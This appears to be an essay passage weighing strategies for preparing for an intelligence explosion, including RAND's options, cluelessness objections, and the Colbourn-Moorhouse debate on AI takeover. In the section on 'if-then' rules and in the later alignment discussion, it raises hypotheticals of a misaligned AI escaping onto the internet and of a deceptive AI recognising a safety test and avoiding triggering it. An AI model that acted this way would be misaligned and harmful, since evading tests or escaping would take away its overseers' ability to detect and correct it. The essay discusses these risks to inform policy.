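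The paper describes seven possible strategies. The United States could try to dominate AI and hold others back, develop it jointly with a group of countries that includes China, or rely on informal coordination and better preparation at home. It could seek a global halt that countries can verify, or stop its own most advanced work and use force if necessary to stop everybody else's. It could trust markets to make AI safe. The last resort, for a world in which prevention has failed, is to build scattered settlements where some people could survive. The right choice depends on five questions:

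| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defences | Stronger case for moving faster |
| Can people and AI coexist stably? | Building advanced AI is more attractive | Restrain it, or protect society in other ways |
| Can countries agree on restraint? | Cooperative limits become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms |
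| Can states suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press ahead while others hold back |

Freedom of Action means investing in things that several of the strategies would need, such as technology for verifying agreements and ways of finding out what computing power other countries have. These would be useful for a joint programme, a global halt or a campaign of deterrence, but much less useful to a country that had decided to leave everything to the market. The plan also covers safety research, security agencies that can adapt to AI, emergency plans and better public understanding of AI. Much of this overlaps with MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, even though RAND starts from American advantage and they start from the interests of present and future people generally. A measure that looks robust for one country may still look threatening to its rivals.

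Other RAND work reaches similar conclusions. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and ends with "no-regret steps" to take first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the government should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. RAND has also run 26 games in which participants deal with severe economic disruption from AI. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) lists the capabilities and plans that the players thought they would need beforehand. The games are an inexpensive way to find gaps in a plan, but they record what participants believe would help, and nobody can yet check those beliefs against a real crisis.

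Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles the strategy of trusting markets, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. The comparison is a fair argument for spending something, but it doesn't settle Croy's question of how much to spend on flexibility. Options also expire. A global halt, for example, would be harder to arrange once several countries had dangerous systems, so a government that wants to keep every option open needs some idea of which will close first.

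### Weapons rules, forecasting tools and space law

When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that countries were setting norms for autonomous weapons, governments had already been discussing the subject at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. If a century of technological progress were compressed into a decade, ten years of talks would span a hundred years' worth of new weapons. This supports starting slow negotiations early, but it also suggests that an early start may not be enough.

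Early work on AI forecasters may not make much difference. When MacAskill and Moorhouse listed better-than-human forecasters among the tools to build, expert forecasters still beat the best language models. Companies have their own reasons to close that gap, and if they would do it anyway, other people's early work on the tools adds little. Getting officials to use the forecasts may be more valuable. A forecaster's record also covers only questions people have already thought to ask, so it is weak evidence of whether AI can warn people of unknown unknowns.

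MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, which is still a year away. They based this mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants. A working group of the UN's space committee is due in 2027 to propose principles for using space resources. The principles could set a precedent for asteroid mining and whatever follows it, but they would be recommendations rather than a treaty, so countries that disliked them could ignore them as easily as the major space powers ignored the Moon Agreement.

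## Could preparing blindly do harm, or miss what matters most?

Several critics give reasons to doubt the insurance argument's assumption that preparation is at worst wasted. If countries ignore the UN's principles on space mining, the world loses little more than some diplomats' time, but it could lose a great deal if the principles are bad and countries follow them for sixty years.

No one seems to have published a lengthy critique of MacAskill and Moorhouse based on the unpredictability objection. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, criticised them directly in March 2025 in the forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but mainly because he thinks an AI takeover is predictable. The philosophers who write about cluelessness make a general argument about acting for the good of everyone, now and in the future. Their argument applies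 here because MacAskill and Moorhouse define grand challenges partly by their effect on future life. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a rival picture of AI but do not reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse.

### If nobody can foresee the effects, who can foresee their sign?

In the insurance example, an intelligence explosion had a 50 per cent chance of happening, the loss at stake was 1,000 and the preparation cost 1. Suppose that a measure averts 1 per cent of the loss if it works, but adds 1 per cent if it backfires. If *q* is the chance that it works, its expected benefit is

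0.5 × 1,000 × 0.01 × (*q* − (1 − *q*)) = 5 × (2*q* − 1)

| Chance that it works | Expected benefit | After the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1 | −2 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 |

At even odds the measure achieves nothing on average, and at 60 to 40 it just covers its cost. If the loss were ten times as large, odds of 51 to 49 would be enough, but even odds would not be, however large the loss. Someone who can say only that the chance is between 40 and 70 per cent cannot tell whether to go ahead.

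Most acts have effects that nobody can foresee. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that this is usually harmless. A person who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. What those children do will matter far more than one safe crossing. These effects don't fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out, because the typical size of the total of many random gains and losses grows with the square root of their number. So nobody can know whether helping her made the world better overall.

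But we have no more reason to think that helping the old lady leads to the good chain of events, and walking past to the bad one, than to think the reverse. Greaves concludes that we should give the two possibilities equal probability. The unforeseeable effects then cancel out in expectation, and the choice depends on the old lady's safety. A known weakness of this kind of reasoning is that the probabilities depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could put the chance of red at one half, because it is either red or not, or at one in however many colours there are. Greaves still thinks the reasoning is much safer than critics such as the philosopher James Lenman suppose.

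Greaves is more worried about decisions in which there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which she calls complex cluelessness. Legal rights for digital minds look like a case of this. There is a specific argument that such rights would lower the risk of AI takeover and another that they would raise it, so their effects on that risk can't be treated as symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short discussion note, argues that her distinction between the easy and the hard cases doesn't hold up, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

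MacAskill answers a version of this worry in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), written with Greaves, though not in his paper with Moorhouse. They argue that AI safety work aims at a particular result, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. That puts *q* above one half, though not necessarily by enough to cover the cost.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider people who know that they are missing something important. A medieval altruist who wanted to help the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without thinking of the benefits of science. They reply that a person can include a "catchall" possibility in their reasoning for everything they haven't thought of. That person may change their mind when they learn more, but this is true of any uncertain decision and does not make the earlier choice irrational.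 This is a fair defence of the altruist's rationality, but his choice would still have harmed the people he converted by force.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares Greaves's title, thinks the catchall is the problem. He argues that to prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone's good, you need some reason to think that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences across the cosmos, would rate it higher. You have no such reason if your picture of the consequences is too coarse, and he says everyone's is, because there are many outcomes no one has thought of and others, such as a takeover by misaligned AI, that people can describe only vaguely. He concludes that no one is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring any act to any other.

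DiGiovanni quotes MacAskill's usual response, which is that the chance of doing unexpected harm cancels out the chance of doing unexpected good. DiGiovanni answers that each new consideration people discover should change what they expect of the undiscovered ones, and it would be a strange coincidence if these changes balanced exactly. Robi Rahman, commenting on the post, took this as good news, since anyone who knows which way their estimate is biased can correct it. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and nobody knows how to add it up, so he thinks we are not entitled to choose a row in the table above.

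Others question his standard. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a forum essay competition, points out that it is unclear when a decision becomes too uncertain for a best guess, so the line DiGiovanni draws may be as arbitrary as the guesses he rejects. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another entry, recommends weighing the reasons for and against particular actions instead of starting from the welfare of the whole universe. The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen have suggested that people who are clueless about the total effects can fall back on simple rules of thumb. DiGiovanni objects that someone must still explain why a given rule would lead to better results. Thorstad has also argued, more modestly than DiGiovanni, that effects on the far future should determine far fewer of our decisions than longtermists suppose.

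DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to impartial altruism on the largest scale, and leaves people free to act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. He also accepts that people can trust their judgement where they understand the mechanism well and have often succeeded in similar cases. A health ministry that stockpiles masks to protect its own citizens from the next pandemic meets both conditions, and can pursue that goal without knowing how saving those citizens will affect the distant future.

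The argument therefore most weakens the case for measures whose value lies far in the future, such as rules for settling other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse can defend masks and disease detection by pointing to the good these would do within a few decades, but they cannot defend their whole programme that way.

Cross-cutting measures are harder to classify. A better adviser would also help somebody planning a coup, even though better advice sounds safe whatever happens, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI that gives everyone expert strategic help among the dangers. DiGiovanni has suggested that even promoting wisdom and cooperation could backfire, for instance by setting off a race to make binding commitments before others do. Elias Schmied, another commenter, doubted that such risks could outweigh the obvious benefits. His view seems right for tools that many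 people can use and check, but less convincing for tools that only one government or company has.

One cautious response is to keep resources until the situation is clearer. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research into what would help, or setting up a fund that pays out when a good opportunity appears. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss why donors might spend money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion. DiGiovanni thinks leaving the choice to the future runs into the same difficulty, because nobody can foresee the effects of that either. But money in a fund is easier to redirect than a law is to change, and being able to reverse a mistake can make up for not knowing the odds. In the example above, if a backfire added only half a per cent to the loss because people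 could undo the measure quickly, the measure would break even with a 47 per cent chance of working.

### Starting the explosion sooner

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most contentious suggestion is that starting the intelligence explosion earlier could slow it down. If researchers improve AI software faster now, there will be less room for improvement when AI begins to do the research itself. The cycle in which AI improves AI would then run out of easy gains sooner, and the fastest period of change would be less extreme. People would also have AI advice for longer before the hardest problems arrived.

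Colbourn called this "a terrible and reckless idea" because nobody knows exactly how capable AI must be before it can start improving itself. A developer who speeds up to spread out the explosion might set it off. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless to accidentally make a sudden explosion in software happen sooner or become more likely. He wanted more investment in measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, and he wanted companies to report the results.

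He did not withdraw the suggestion, but his answer undermines most of it for now. The act is helpful below the threshold but dangerous near it, so anyone who proposes it needs to know where the threshold is. The strong form of the objection applies to this one measure, and better forecasting of AI in general would not be enough to justify the measure.

Other suggestions have a similar problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country with a comfortable lead could slow down. Colbourn feared that building such a lead would provoke rivals into sabotaging one another's AI projects, a situation known as mutual assured AI malfunction. Moorhouse wondered whether that might be more stable than the alternatives, and Colbourn partly agreed, though he would much prefer a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that putting all AGI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to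 cut corners on safety, but would give more power to whoever ran it.

Their caution about digital minds is easier to defend. Besides the effect on takeover, they warn that concern for AI welfare could rule out some methods of aligning and controlling AI. And if every copy of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. They recommend research before rights, so they don't have to guess whether granting rights would do more good than harm. But if companies are going to build digital minds anyway, that research also has a deadline.

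### Can early rules fix mistakes in place?

MacAskill and Moorhouse often argue that we should act early because early decisions last. The most recent significant international agreement on space has stood for nearly sixty years. Technical standards and laws from the early internet still shape it. If norms made today survive into an intelligence explosion, people who want good norms should write them now.

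But bad norms last just as long as good ones. Someone drafting rules for asteroid mining today knows very little about the companies, machines and possibly digital people those rules will govern. Collingridge thought that a technology is easiest to control when we know least about it. When early rules last, this problem gets worse, because people will still be living under them after they learn more.

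Temporary rules are a partial answer. Besides limits on space resources that start only after a trigger, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits that expire and a provisional ban on missions beyond the solar system, to give people time to think with better AI. Waiting a few years to settle a galaxy would lose little, whereas nobody can call back a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light.

Even a temporary rule can stay in place too long. If a century's worth of change happened in a decade, a treaty reviewed every five years would go through fifty years' worth between reviews. It would be better to tie reviews to events than to fixed dates. Choosing those events in advance takes some foresight, but much less than writing the final rule.

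Colbourn's more serious objection to "if-then" rules is that by the time anyone confirms the "if" has happened, it may be too late for the "then", because a dangerous AI could already have escaped onto the internet. Moorhouse conceded that a naive rule could fail this way, especially since a deceptive AI might know about the test and avoid triggering it. But he replied that most of the rules he had in mind are not meant to prevent takeover.

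Both are right, but about different rules. The size of the space economy is public and changes fairly slowly, so a rule that depends on it should work. A rule that depends on what an AI can secretly do needs a trigger set well below the danger point, which means accepting many false alarms.

Some agreements cannot be temporary. If the United States and China promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, the promise is valuable only if the country that builds superintelligence first cannot revise it. Yet MacAskill and Moorhouse also list technology for making unbreakable commitments among the dangers, because two countries could be stuck with a deal they both regret. They advise people to be ready to change their minds dramatically, and it is hard to see how a country could do that while keeping an irrevocable promise. A narrow promise, such as not to conquer the other side, would reduce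 this problem because it leaves less to get wrong than a detailed plan for dividing up the future.

### Is everything except takeover a distraction?

Colbourn mainly objects that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume people can align or control superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible even in principle. If people can't, he argues, misaligned AI will take over, and no one will ever face questions about digital rights or asteroid mining. He therefore wants an enforced global moratorium on superintelligence, and complains that the paper never mentions one.

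Moorhouse replied that a risk which would ruin everything else does not automatically deserve all the effort. A car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the preparations, he wrote, but couples don't spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn answered that crashes are unlikely, and suggested a different comparison, in which one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list believe is a death trap.

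Moorhouse also quantified the disagreement. Suppose one person thinks takeover has a 1 per cent chance and another thinks 60 per cent. Work on preventing takeover matters only if takeover would otherwise happen, and other work matters only if it would not. If both kinds of work are equally tractable and equally neglected, the second person should value takeover work 60 times as highly as the first does, and other work about 0.4 times (40/99) as highly. Colbourn substituted his own estimate of about 90 per cent, which changes these multiples to 90 and about 0.1.

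These ratios compare two people's views of the same work, but someone deciding what to fund needs to compare the two kinds of work. On the same assumptions, a person at 60 per cent should value takeover work 1.5 times as highly as the rest, and a person at 90 per cent should value it nine times as highly. Because the best opportunities in any field run out as people fund them, even the person at 90 per cent would have a reason to spend something on other preparation.

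Colbourn rejected the assumption of equal tractability. He thinks the only workable way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, which would make the other work redundant. But he would allow a moratorium to end once people could build superintelligence safely, or once the world had agreed to accept the remaining risk. In a footnote, he writes that the other issues would then become relevant. So even on his view, preparing for them now is early rather than pointless. A long moratorium would be a good time to do it.

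The likelihood of an AI takeover depends partly on how reliable alignment has to be. Colbourn thought it needed at least thirteen "nines", a failure rate of about one in ten trillion, because AI systems will act trillions of times. A commenter called Sharmake thought one or two nines might be enough, since an AI would probably get only hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape. But with two nines, a thousand chances would still produce about ten failures, so Sharmake's argument also depends on developers learning enough from catching an AI in one attempt to prevent the others. Colbourn doubted that they would catch it.

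Moorhouse was also wary of deriving bold forecasts from theory alone. In the 1970s, he recalled, there were plausible arguments that population growth would exhaust basic materials and cause collapse by 2000. People who disagreed could not name the inventions that would prevent it, but the collapse did not come. Unpredictability is therefore also a reason to doubt Colbourn's view, because if nobody can foresee the results of an intelligence explosion, nobody should be 90 per cent sure of a takeover. The same uncertainty rules out being sure that things will go well, and Moorhouse claimed only that avoiding takeover was more likely than not.

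Colbourn and Moorhouse came closest to the unpredictability objection when Colbourn suggested that unknown unknowns are more likely to cause extinction than a good future. He was referring to Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, the idea that some discovery may be so dangerous that it destroys civilisation by default. Moorhouse replied that he would most like a competent, well-prepared society to go on making discoveries. His second choice was an indefinite halt to research that could produce nasty surprises, and the worst option was for a badly prepared society to learn many new things at once. Colbourn wrote that the world is heading for the worst option.

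In Moorhouse's ranking, preparation is very important because it makes the difference between the best outcome and the worst. But the ranking also implies that if preparation is failing, halting is better than carrying on. He later accepted that he and MacAskill should perhaps have emphasised pausing more. Colbourn welcomed their proposals for a union of computer scientists and for international rules on testing AI before release. Someone unsure whether Moorhouse or Colbourn is right about takeover could support both proposals today.

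### What if AI is a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with both sides of that exchange. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

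METR's time horizons show that AI capabilities have since advanced faster than the trend of early 2025, but we cannot tell from a software test how quickly hospitals or courts will change. MacAskill and Moorhouse would answer that AI's effects need not depend on these institutions changing. They expect robots and AI eventually to replace human labour throughout industry, so new factories would not need to retrain anyone. How quickly that happens depends on whether governments let these automated businesses grow and whether customers trust them.

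The essay also recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever form it takes. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to hire more technical experts, require companies to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI. They think people with very different views of AI could agree on most of this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give very similar advice on government expertise and defensive technology. Neither pair thinks useful preparation requires a detailed forecast, and a government could adopt these measures without deciding how fast AI will change the world.

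Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining it to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of them failed. They favour competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear concentrated power and want many people to have access to advanced AI, but they would withhold dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons, and they see advantages in a strong lead for one group of countries.

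They also disagree about how much time there will be to learn from mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to see AI fail in limited ways and fix the problems as they arise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that "the usual method of institutional learning via trial and error" will be too slow. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, early rules on digital minds or space are mostly premature, and governments will write better ones later.

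Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models and more competition could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever arrived. They would still pursue these policies, but cautiously and ready to change course. That is sensible advice for competition policy, which a government can revise, but it is less helpful for open models, because nobody can take back the copies once a company has published one.
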